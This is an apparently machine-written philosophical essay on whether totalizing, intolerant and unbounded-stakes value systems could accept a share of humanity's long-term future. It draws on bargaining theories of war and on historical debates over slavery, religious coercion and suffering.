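# Value systems that refuse a share of the future: totalizing, intolerant and unbounded-stakes views

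## Sharing the future among rival values, and three ways a view can refuse

A share-based settlement is an agreement that divides resources, territory or influence over the future among people with different values, and lets each party use its share as it thinks best. Philosophers who study the long-term future discuss settlements that would divide billions of galaxies, which humanity may be able to reach if it survives and learns to travel between stars. People who disagree deeply about what is worth having would then need some way to decide what to do with those galaxies.

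The disagreement may well grow. People of very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and personal freedom, largely because these help with almost any aim. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to expect that agreement to weaken once a rich society has plenty of such goods and turns to what it values for its own sake. A life designed for pure pleasure would look less and less like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In a later note, *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill advises against choosing an ideal end state. He would rather aim for a society that has the means to find its way to a very good future, and his provisional list of those means includes the ability to gain from trade.

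Some moral and religious views seem incompatible with sharing the future. Their holders claim all of it, object to what others would do with their shares, or believe in stakes so large that everyone else's concerns are negligible by comparison.

### One galaxy for one side, the rest for the other

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people hold common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by the sum of wellbeing in it, so adding happy lives always makes it better. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds what a companion essay, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, calls a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any time on a restored Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. The utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future very close to the best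 it could have hoped for.

*No Easy Eutopia* defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. It measures value with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if a person who holds the view in question would be indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin between the best future and extinction. By that measure, the utilitarians give up only one part in 20 billion of the best future's value, because the essay counts 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect and, on their view, value grows in proportion to resources.

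Whether that part is really "almost nothing" is open to dispute. Nick Bostrom proposed a similar split in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals and everything else turned into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the only thing the preserve changes is what happens inside the Milky Way. There it may mean 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. To excuse this because the loss is a small fraction of the total seemed to him like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. (He shared the intuitive preference for the preserve. He doubted only that it fits with taking morality very seriously.)

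Haggstrom imagines a single programmer who could have given the utilitarian everything, whereas utilitarians negotiating a settlement cannot get the Milky Way just by wanting it. They concede it because they might lose more in a conflict. A weaker version of his point still holds, because a consistent utilitarian still sees the conceded galaxy as an enormous loss and has a standing reason to take it back if she ever safely can.

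The example works because four things are true of it. The good that each side wants can be divided, so that some of it is worth having without the rest. One side needs very little. Neither side minds what the other does with its share. And both keep the bargain, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI might secure through contracts that nobody can break. (They also warn that threats could spoil the whole arrangement.)

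The second of these conditions rests on a distinction between satiable and linear views. Someone with a satiable view gets nearly everything she wants from a small share. On a linear view, twice the resources are worth twice as much, however much one already has. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues suppose that most people would be content with a galaxy or two, as far as their selfish desires go. Moral aims are usually harder to satisfy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom observed that with every year of delay in settling the universe, a vast number of possible happy lives are lost. By the same reasoning, such lives are also lost whenever a galaxy is put to some other use.

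But selfish desires can be linear too. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or who would collect galaxies as others collect coins. They add that a very rich person has already bought the things she tires of quickly, so her remaining desires are the ones that can't be satisfied. *No Easy Eutopia* also argues at length that few plausible moral views are easy to satisfy once their details are worked out. The assumption that the majority would be content in the Milky Way may therefore be the weakest one in the example.

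When neither side is satiable, the parties can sometimes do better by using the same resources together than by dividing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if one use of resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a shared society of very blissful, very wise beings, and each might get far more than it would from using half the resources separately. Similar views can be less compatible than different ones. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both prize worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because no single act of worship can honour both gods as each requires.

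Two linear views with no such shared use have little to gain from trade. Each side keeps what it started with and gets only that much value. The outcome is disappointing, but neither side has refused anything.

### What each kind of refusal consists in

A view can want the whole future and still accept a part of it. The table puts some simple versions of these views on a common scale, where 1 is the best the holder could hope for and 0 is an empty universe. The figures are illustrative. The last row assumes that other people use the remainder in ways the holder condemns, and that a galaxy used badly is as bad as a galaxy used well is good.

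| Kind of view | One galaxy in 20 billion | Half of everything | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.00000000005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intolerant | nearly −1 | 0 | 1 |

A totalizing view holds that the whole future should follow it. The linear utilitarian has such a view, since she can say what ought to happen in every galaxy. But she still prefers half the future to nothing, and a billion galaxies to half a billion, so others can bargain with her. A totalizing view rules out a division only when the first condition fails and its good cannot be divided. The extreme case is the all-or-nothing view, which gives part of the future no value without the rest.

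A religion might hold that its promised age begins only when every person on every settled world has accepted it. Its followers would gain nothing from having a galaxy of their own, or even every galaxy but one. Disputes over holy places have the same structure on a small scale. Althaus and colleagues give the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, the holiest place in Judaism and the site of the Al-Aqsa Mosque, where each side's claim to sovereignty excludes the other's.

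The third condition, that neither side minds what the other does, fails for an intolerant view. Its holder counts what others do within their own shares as bad and wants it stopped. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a secular example. On some environmentalist views, and on some that give priority to preventing suffering, any wide settlement of other star systems would be a catastrophe, whoever did it and however they divided the stars. Giving the environmentalists more galaxies would help only because they would leave those galaxies unsettled. Religious fundamentalists often condemn many more things, and Althaus and colleagues mention homosexuality, divorce and even music. Nazism is the worst case they discuss. It demanded the elimination of Jews and others wherever they lived, so no division or shared use of resources could have satisfied both the Nazis and their victims.

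A view that looks modest because it needs few resources can also be intolerant of what others do with theirs. Suppose someone thinks a single star system of happy people achieves more than half of all the good there could be. Suppose she also tallies goods and bads separately, puts a limit on each, and treats the two alike. Then one star system of bad things takes her more than halfway to the worst possible total of bads. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars and shows that, on her view, the future loses more than half of its achievable value if one part in 10^22 goes to bad uses.

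An unbounded-stakes view sets no upper limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. It fails the second condition in an extreme form, because no amount is ever enough. The table gives every view its own scale from 0 to 1, so it cannot show the problem this causes. The problem arises when somebody drops those separate scales and adds the views together.

Total utilitarianism is the standard philosophical example. Suppose a planner gives it a weight of one in a million and gives the rest to a view on which 10^24 thriving people are as good as things can get. On Haggstrom's figures, the utilitarian use of the Milky Way would support 10^45 beings. If both views count in the same unit, which is a large assumption, the planner compares about 10^39 for the utilitarian use with about 10^24 for the other. The planner therefore gives the utilitarians the Milky Way too, and the majority view gets no preserve.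 The method of adding up values produces this result even though the utilitarian view never refused a share.

These three features often occur together, but any one of them can occur alone. The imagined religion needs universal acceptance, but the good it seeks is limited, and its followers need not think outsiders live wickedly. Someone who wants only to stop cruelty to animals is intolerant of that one practice but may leave the rest of the future to others. A believer who considers her own salvation infinitely good has unbounded stakes, but she may neither want anyone else's share of the future nor object to how her neighbours live.

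### Two meanings of "fanaticism", and moral conviction

Writers on these questions use the word "fanaticism" in two unrelated senses. The first comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, where expected-value fanaticism is the thesis that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain modest good. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, defines it as the claim that for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some larger value U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. In one of her examples, one charity saves one life for certain, and another has a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The second saves ten lives on average, so somebody who maximises the expected number of lives saved must choose it, although it will almost certainly save no one.

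Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that rejecting this thesis, which many people find absurd, has stranger consequences; one is that a choice made today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. The thesis matters for sharing the future because a linear view can favour wild gambles over safe and pleasant futures. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Someone with a linear view should take the gamble. This doesn't make her hateful or closed-minded, and she may be quite unsure that her view is right.

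Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a mindset with three features that reinforce one another: absolute certainty about facts and morals; a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"; and readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each feature comes in degrees, and the most dangerous form requires high levels of all three. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who lacks the certainty and could therefore still change his mind. Expected-value fanaticism differs almost completely from ideological fanaticism on certainty, since it is a claim about acting on possibilities that one thinks very unlikely.

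Strong moral conviction is different from refusing to share. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, whose views were radical for his time, but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. A person can be sure that a cause is right and still bargain with its opponents. Conviction does make this harder on average. Althaus and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005), who found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and less cooperative. But fervour is a poor guide to whether a share of the future could satisfy someone, since a zealot might want only a small part of it, while a gentle and hesitant person might hold an all-or-nothing view.

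Proposals for dealing with such views fall into four groups: refuse to settle, admit every view but limit its influence, exclude some views, or separate them by territory. Defenders of these proposals disagree about whether anyone can justify an exclusion without assuming that the excluded views are wrong, how firm the refusals are in practice, and what can be learned from past settlements between hostile creeds. They also disagree about whether reflection would soften these views, and what would be lost by admitting or excluding them.

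## When a view accepts or rejects a share

Whether people accept a share of the future depends partly on what they expect to get without an agreement. If they expect a fight for the whole, the relevant theory is the one political scientists use to explain war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard statement of that theory, and it starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. Whatever border a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and save the lives and money.

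In Fearon's simplest example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and this is their fallback. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

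Fearon describes three reasons rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to lie about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit both sides but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and nobody can stop them. Or the disputed good may be indivisible, so that none of the possible divisions is one both sides would prefer to fighting.

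He finds indivisibility the least convincing of the three, because governments can usually add money to a deal or link it to another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. That reply works less well against someone who will accept only the whole future, because nothing is left to offer her in exchange.

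Fearon's theory explains how war is possible, but it may not predict which disputes lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

### The smallest share each side will take

A small extension of Fearon's model, with illustrative numbers, covers intolerant views. Two parties, A and B, dispute a stock of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight lowers each side's payoff by c, whoever wins. Each party values each unit it holds at 1. A counts each unit B holds as a loss of λ, and B counts each unit A holds as a loss of λ′. If λ is 0, A doesn't care what B does with his share. If λ is 9, A considers a galaxy in B's hands nine times as bad as a galaxy in her own hands is good.

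A share s is worth s − λ(1 − s) to A. A fight is worth p − λ(1 − p) − c. She accepts the share if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

s ≥ p − c/(1 + λ)

B compares (1 − s) − λ′s with (1 − p) − λ′p − c, and so he accepts if:

s ≤ p + c/(1 + λ′)

The cost is divided by 1 + λ because A gains in two ways when a unit passes to her: she can use it, and B no longer can. Fearon notes that in his own model, what matters is the cost of a war relative to what the winner stands to gain. The more A and B hate what the other would do, the smaller the cost of the same fight looks to them relative to the gain.

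With p = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the limits are as follows.

| Case | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is intolerant | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only A is intolerant (λ = 9) | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Both are intolerant (λ = λ′ = 9) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Neither is intolerant, and A counts no cost of fighting | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Intolerance on both sides shrinks the range to a tenth of its width but doesn't close it. Intolerance on one side is an advantage in bargaining, because it raises the least that A will take and leaves B's limit where it was. (Where in the range they settle is a separate question, to which the Nash bargaining solution is one answer.)

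In the last row, A doesn't mind fighting, so the range now exists only because B wants to avoid a fight. If B didn't mind fighting either, the only division left would be the one that matches the odds, 0.30 for A, and neither would prefer it to war.

Fearon sets aside people who enjoy fighting for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to consider them, citing the Japanese soldiers who saw death for the emperor as the highest honour and the tens of thousands of volunteers who travelled from more than eighty countries to join ISIS. If the fight itself is worth 0.25 to A, she needs a share of at least 0.55. B will concede at most 0.50, so no division can satisfy them both.

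The outcome also depends on what the cost of war consists of. So far c has been a loss that each side suffers separately, such as its own dead. Suppose instead that a war destroys a fifth of the disputed galaxies and costs nothing else. Tolerant parties would still both accept any share for A from 0.24 to 0.44. But if λ and λ′ are both 9, A needs at least 0.42 and B will concede at most 0.26, so no split is acceptable to both. Each dislikes the other's holdings so much that both benefit from the destruction. Both would still rather agree to leave every galaxy empty, which each values at 0, than fight a war worth −4.8 to A and −1.6 to B.

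### Bluffing and overconfidence

When the range is narrow, a disagreement about who would win may prevent a settlement. In the model, the parties can agree on a division only if A's estimate of her own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by no more than the width of the range. The gap can be up to 40 percentage points when both are tolerant, but only 4 when both are intolerant. If B thinks A has a 30 per cent chance and A thinks she has 35, the tolerant pair can still settle but the intolerant pair can't.

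Rivals could in principle compare what they know, but Fearon explains that each gains by exaggerating, so neither learns anything from a statement the other can make without risk or sacrifice. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how well their army could fight, but they couldn't have proved it without revealing how they planned to win.

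The same problem affects claims about values. A tolerant A would accept a share of 0.10, but if she can persuade B that her λ is 9, he will expect her to refuse anything below 0.28. So she has a reason to describe her cause as sacred whether or not she would fight for it, and B learns little by asking her. Experiments and civil wars give better evidence of how firm such refusals are. A signal is convincing only if a more moderate party would be unwilling to send it, and in Fearon's account, sending one often means running a real risk of war.

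Fearon considers only rational parties, who would agree about the odds if they had the same information. Ideological fanatics can misjudge the odds even when neither side is hiding information. Althaus and colleagues point out that ISIS, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its military. They doubt that fanaticism makes bluffing much worse, but they expect it to increase overconfidence. If they are right, people who are both certain of victory and intolerant are especially hard to settle with, because their certainty widens the disagreement about the odds and their intolerance means that a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a settlement.

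### Drawing lots for the whole

Now suppose A has an all-or-nothing view. The whole is worth 1 to her, and any smaller share is worth 0. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.2, a fight is worth p − c = 0.1, so she turns down every share, even 99 per cent. If her chance of winning were only 0.1, a fight would be worth −0.1, and she would submit even if B offered her nothing. In both cases, B cannot change her decision by offering a larger share, only by changing her chance of winning or what she would lose by fighting.

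She can, however, accept a winner-take-all lottery. She will agree to any chance of the whole of at least p − c, which is 0.10 here. A tolerant B with a linear view will agree to give her any chance up to p + c, which is 0.50. This is the same range that two tolerant linear parties had for shares.

Fearon mentions such devices. Sicilian Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves. Rival claimants to the Spanish throne, whose dispute set off the Franco-Prussian War, could in principle have taken turns as king, although he thinks this would have broken too many conventions to work.

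Robert Powell generalises the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A war over something indivisible is itself a lottery. If the two sides drew lots with the same odds instead, each would have the same chance of winning without the losses of fighting. So there is always some agreement that both prefer to war, even when the good is indivisible or the leaders like taking risks. Powell concludes that the parties fail to agree because they can't trust each other to abide by the result, and that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

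Even a lottery that everyone honours is wasteful compared with a division. Suppose A has a linear view and B has a satiable one, and B gets 99 per cent of what he wants from 1 per cent of the resources. A can take the other 99 per cent, so each of them gets about 99 per cent of what they want. Two all-or-nothing parties of equal strength can do no better than an even chance each of getting everything, and one of them will end up with nothing.

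A single all-or-nothing party is enough to cause most of this loss. If the satiable B has to draw lots with her at even odds, he has only a 50% chance of getting what he wants, even though a hundredth of the resources would satisfy him. The people who are easiest to satisfy lose the most from such a lottery. A linear B would mind much less, because he values an even chance of everything as much as a guaranteed half.

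The loser also seems to have little reason to comply. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. In an even match with c = 0.2, an all-or-nothing party who has just lost the draw has nothing, and a fight is still worth 0.3 to her, just as it was before the draw.

The result of the draw will hold only if, by the time she learns that she has lost, her chance of winning a fight has fallen below her cost of fighting. The parties could hand their weapons to a neutral body before the draw, but that body must be strong enough to restrain the loser, and both must trust it not to take everything for itself. Unbreakable contracts would also solve the problem, and superintelligent AI might make them possible, according to Forethought's account of trade. Some losers would comply simply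 because they had given their word, but people who think their cause justifies any means can't offer much assurance that they would.

### Promises made while weak

The same difficulty arises with ordinary shares whenever the balance of power may change. Suppose the all-or-nothing A has only a 10 per cent chance of winning today. She signs a peace and sincerely means to keep it for now, because she expects to lose more than she would gain by fighting. Later her chance rises to 50 per cent and fighting is worth 0.3 to her, so she resumes the fight.

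B can foresee this. If nearly everything at stake lies in the more distant future, attacking now is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to him, while waiting for the later war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. He therefore has a reason to attack his neighbour while she is keeping the peace, unless something can bind her to keep it.

A declining state may attack a rising power even if the rising power doesn't want everything. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Powell shows that bargains break down when power shifts quickly and by more than the parties gain from avoiding a fight. In the illustration, B will fight now if the least A would accept after her rise is more than the most B would concede today. This assumes that the damage from a war lasts as long as the gains from winning it. A's chance of winning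 would have to rise from 30 per cent to more than 70 per cent for B to fight if both are tolerant, but only to more than 34 per cent if both are intolerant. If the change is gradual, the parties can keep adjusting the division as it happens, but with an all-or-nothing party they could adjust only the odds of a lottery.

A settlement can itself cause the shift in power, because some concessions make the other side stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Shares of the future would often be such concessions, since galaxies that provide somewhere to live also provide energy and materials for war.

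Powell also uses the 1930s to argue that knowing more about an opponent doesn't always make peace more likely. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. As his aims became clearer, British leaders concluded that he wanted more than they would ever grant. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

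Fanatics may find it especially hard to make credible promises. Althaus and colleagues suggest that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their offers of help, because someone who thinks you are evil has little reason to keep a promise to you. Their example is the non-aggression pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which Germany broke by invading in 1941. This distrust can also do harm when it is mistaken, because a fanatic who would keep her word has trouble proving it.

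The same issue arises over a shorter time when either side could attack suddenly. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. He doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself, but he thinks it makes other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

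An advantage to attacking first can easily rule out a settlement between intolerant parties, because the range of shares both would accept is already narrow. If A has a 40 per cent chance of winning when she attacks first and a 20 per cent chance when B does, tolerant parties can still settle on a share for her between 0.20 and 0.40. But if λ and λ′ are both 9, she needs at least 0.38 and he will concede at most 0.22, so they cannot settle. The range widens when defence is easier than attack. If A has a 20 per cent chance when she attacks and a 40 per cent chance when she defends, even the intolerant pair can settle on a share between 0.18 and 0.42. Althaus and colleagues think that colonising space might favour defenders in this way, in which case the two sides could keep the peace without trusting each other's promises.

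## The case for refusing to settle

Bargaining theory covers what a party will accept given her aims, but not whether she is right to refuse. Many people who refused to settle had reasons they could defend in public, and some of those reasons are now accepted by almost everyone.

### Wrongs on someone else's territory

In 1854 the United States Congress let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska decide whether to allow slavery, which an 1820 agreement had banned there. The arrangement resembled a share-based settlement. Senator Stephen Douglas, who wrote the law, defended it as self-government.

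In *No Compromise with Slavery*, an address he gave in New York that February, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison rejected every arrangement of this kind. "Oppression is not a matter of latitude or longitude," he said. American law already treated enslaving an African as piracy, and he saw no difference between that and enslaving someone born on American soil. He argued that New York had freed its slaves in 1827 because slavery was wrong, and that this reason applied equally in Georgia. He was equally critical of moderates who would leave slavery alone where it existed as long as it didn't spread. If admitting another slave state would be a sin, he asked, why was it no sin to stay in a union with fifteen? He compared the moderates to a man who is friendly with fifteen pickpockets but has scruples about a sixteenth.

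In his *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise* that October, Abraham Lincoln argued from the principle of self-government itself. He agreed that people should do as they please with whatever is exclusively their own, and he had no wish to interfere with Virginia's oyster laws. But a slave is a man, he argued, and anyone who governs another man without his consent is a despot. The argument's only premise about the slave is that he is a man, and Lincoln told the same audience that he was not calling for political and social equality between the races.

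His point threatens the usual defence of share-based settlements, which is that what each party does with her share is her own business. That may be true of a share that contains only oyster beds, or one where everybody has chosen to live, but it is false of a share whose inhabitants include people who never agreed to the terms. Lincoln also noticed that the first few settlers of a territory make a choice that the many who follow can't easily undo, a problem that could arise without slavery. In a settlement over galaxies, nearly everyone affected would come later.

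The best reply to Garrison is also Lincoln's. Even if a practice is wrong everywhere, it may not be right to stop it everywhere regardless of the consequences. Lincoln hated slavery, yet he accepted the Constitution's protection of it in the South and even the return of runaways. He would have let it spread if the only alternative was the end of the Union, as he would accept any great evil to avoid a greater one.

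Garrison's own refusal was more limited than it sounds. He called on the free states to leave the Union but proposed no punishment for slaveholders. He expected slavery to collapse once the South stood alone, because the threat of northern force helped prevent slave revolts. If he was wrong, secession would have ended the North's complicity but left slavery in place.

But Lincoln's reply is weaker when the settlement is meant to be permanent. In his account, the founders had tolerated slavery "only by necessity", had kept it out of the Northwest Territory, and had treated it like a cancer that a surgeon would one day begin to cut out. A contract that nobody could ever break would offer no such prospect, so someone who could accept Lincoln's compromise might reasonably refuse it.

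### Error and the loss of souls

The religious argument for refusing begins with concern for the people outside the faith. In 408 Augustine wrote *Letter 93* to Vincentius, who led a small group of Donatists. The Donatists were North African Christians whose movement had broken with the Catholic Church about a century earlier. Roman emperors were punishing them with fines and exile, and Vincentius objected that nobody should force people to be righteous. Augustine replied that if a man delirious with fever were running towards his own destruction, a friend would seize him and tie him up. He also cited the householder in Luke's Gospel who orders his servants to "compel them to come in". He concluded that we should judge coercion by whether it drives a person towards good or bad.

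Suppose someone believes that error can lead to eternal loss. To her, a settlement that sets aside a share of the future where nobody hears the truth is like an agreement to stay out of a town where people are dying of a curable disease. She may not want the town for herself, but she wants to bring in the medicine, and an agreement that keeps her out seems monstrous to her.

Augustine at first thought that Catholics should rely on argument alone, because frightened people would only pretend to convert. His colleagues persuaded him to support force by citing examples, including his own town, which had left Donatism out of fear of imperial laws and now detested it. Some converts told the Catholics that they had long wanted to join but had feared violence from other Donatists. Others admitted that they had never bothered to look into the question. This evidence is hard to trust, since people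 living under laws against Donatism had good reason to sound grateful.

Later popes kept the principle. Pius IX, in *Quanta Cura* (1864), used Augustine's phrase "liberty of perdition" for an unlimited freedom to publish one's ideas. Leo XIII, in *Libertas* (1888), thought it contrary to reason that truth and error should have equal rights. He believed that most people can't see through clever falsehoods, and that rulers should therefore protect them from lies as they protect the weak from violence. He allowed governments to tolerate error to avoid a greater evil. But he described the Church's acceptance of modern liberties as a response to extraordinary times, so anyone making a deal on that basis might wonder whether the Church would still accept those liberties once times improved.

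Pius XII (1953), in *Ci Riesce*, considered an arrangement very close to a share-based settlement. Each state in a community of states would regulate religion for its own citizens and let citizens of the other states practise their faiths within its penal laws. He held that error has "no right to exist, to be spread or to be activated", but he thought a Catholic state could join such a community if toleration served a higher good. He argued that God could repress all error and doesn't, so the duty to repress it can't be absolute. A believer who reasons this way can sign a settlement and keep it, though she will never concede that the other parties are entitled to teach what they teach.

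The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) went further. The bishops declared that everyone has a right to be free from coercion in religion, within the limits of public order, and that people keep this right even if they make no effort to seek the truth. They based it on human dignity and on the nature of faith, which has to be free. They also reaffirmed that Catholicism is the one true religion and that individuals and societies have a moral duty towards it. The Catholic view remained totalizing, but the Church no longer claimed that force should serve it. John Courtney Murray, a Jesuit theologian who helped to draft the declaration, wrote in *Religious Freedom* (1966) that many opponents objected less to religious freedom than to the idea that doctrine develops. He added that theologians still had to explain how the papal teaching of 1864 had developed into that of 1965.

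The claim that faith must be free does not fully answer Augustine. He agreed that nobody becomes good against his will, but he thought fear made people examine the evidence and then believe willingly. The claim also does not answer Leo, who wanted censorship to protect listeners and could leave the speaker's beliefs alone. The appeal to dignity answers both men, but only for someone who thinks a person's right to be left alone can outweigh the loss of his soul.

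Pierre Bayle's reply, in his *Philosophical Commentary* (1686), doesn't depend on that premise. Every sect believes it has the truth, so a rule that lets the true church use force will in practice encourage all of them to use it. Augustine, for example, complained in his letter that the Donatists had themselves asked emperors to act against their rivals, and objected to such appeals only after they lost.

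### Suffering that happiness elsewhere can't offset

People who give priority to preventing suffering can refuse a settlement even if they have no religious beliefs and want no territory. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Suppose a settlement gives one galaxy to torturers and 999 to people who live wonderfully. Anyone who calls this arrangement good on the whole has to weigh the agony of the torturers' victims against benefits that go entirely to other people.

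Suffering-focused views vary in strictness. A mild one gives suffering extra weight, but enough happiness can still make up for it. A stricter one holds that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, such as prolonged torture. The strictest gives happiness no positive value. On either of the last two views, an empty universe may be better than an almost entirely blissful one.

The best reply is that most people with such views don't need to refuse, because they can bargain for limits on how others use their shares. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the other parties would cause one unit of extreme suffering in each galaxy they control. If someone focused on preventing suffering takes half of the galaxies and leaves them empty, 500 units remain. If she gives up her half in return for a ban that prevents 99 per cent of the suffering everywhere, 10 units remain. She should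 prefer the ban, and the others gain 500 galaxies from it. Although she seems uncompromising, she may be easier to deal with than someone who wants territory, provided that somebody can enforce the ban. She also has a strong reason to avoid war, in which either side may commit atrocities or threaten them.

That bargain won't satisfy people who hold the strictest view, because ordinary lives also contain grief and illness. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering should kill everyone painlessly if he could. Limits strict enough to satisfy such a ruler would leave nobody alive to use the shares. Many suffering-focused writers reject this conclusion, and Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), urges people who share his priorities to cooperate with those who don't.

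### Agreements that nobody should make

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that nobody should agree to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, even for the sake of peace. By this he means a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat human beings as human. He calls such agreements rotten compromises, and his cases include the Munich agreement of 1938 and the American Constitution's accommodation of slavery. Margalit is generally in favour of compromise, and thinks people should often accept an unjust peace because peace matters so much.

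Margalit forbids less than Garrison's slogans suggest. A government may know about a cruel regime, lack the power to end it, and live beside it without having agreed to anything rotten. But it must not help keep the regime going, and an agreement can do that in concrete ways. Lincoln complained that the Constitution made northerners catch runaway slaves. Garrison quoted a Tennessee editor who admitted that slaveholders relied on the free states for protection against revolt. A settlement over galaxies would help a tyrant in the same ways if it guaranteed his borders and sent his refugees back. If it instead protected the right to leave and banned slavery in every share, Margalit's argument would give no reason to refuse it.

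The obvious objection is that refusing to settle can make things worse for the victims. If refusing leads to a war that the regime wins, the regime may rule twice as many people, who could fairly complain about the principles of those who refused to sign. An absolute ban on settling is easier to defend as a rule for negotiators, who seldom have to live under the regime and can too easily convince themselves that every alternative is worse.

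Margalit's argument also depends on the meaning of "inhuman". He applies the word to the cruel and humiliating treatment of human beings, which most people can recognise. Someone who thinks that farm animals matter as much as people, or that a godless education destroys children, could use his argument to refuse many more agreements.

### Hare's fanatic

The philosopher R. M. Hare hoped to defeat the worst moral views by reasoning alone. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to every similar case, including cases in which he would suffer himself. A Nazi who says that Jews ought to die must accept that he should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare imagined presenting such a man with evidence that his own parents were Jews. He thought that most Nazis would change their minds, but that an exceptional one might reply that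 he and his family should then go to the gas chambers.

Hare called this man a fanatic, meaning someone who puts an ideal above everybody's interests, including his own. This is close to ideological fanaticism, although Hare's fanatic need not hate anyone. Hare conceded that he had no argument that would move the man, whose position is perfectly consistent. Hare could say only that such people are rare, and that most support for Nazism came from people who had false beliefs or had failed to imagine themselves in the victims' place.

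In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he tried to do better. He argued that I can't fully know what a victim's situation is like for her unless I come to want, as strongly as she does, that it not happen to me if I were in her place. A fanatic who understood all his victims in this way would have to weigh their preferences alongside his own. His ideal would count as one more preference, and the fact that he regards it as moral would give it no extra weight. Even if he wanted his victims dead ten times as strongly as each of them wanted to live, the preferences of eleven victims would outweigh his.

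One difficulty is that a torturer may seem to understand his victim's pain very well without sharing her wish for it to stop. Another is that the result depends on how many people hold each preference. Suppose a million Nazis want a thousand people dead, and each wants it only a hundredth as strongly as a victim wants to live. If each victim's wish counts as 1, the Nazis' preferences add up to 10,000 and the victims' to 1,000. Hare accepted that a strong enough preference would win in principle, but replied that such cases don't arise in the real world. His reply is less reassuring about a distant future in which a movement might be able to multiply its members at will.

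The number of people who hold an ideal would stop mattering if ideals about other people's lives did not count. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), proposed excluding "external" preferences, which concern what other people should have or do. The million Nazis' ideal would then carry no weight against their victims. Garrison's wish that slaves should be free would also be excluded, but the slaves' own wish to be free would still count, and that is enough to condemn slavery.

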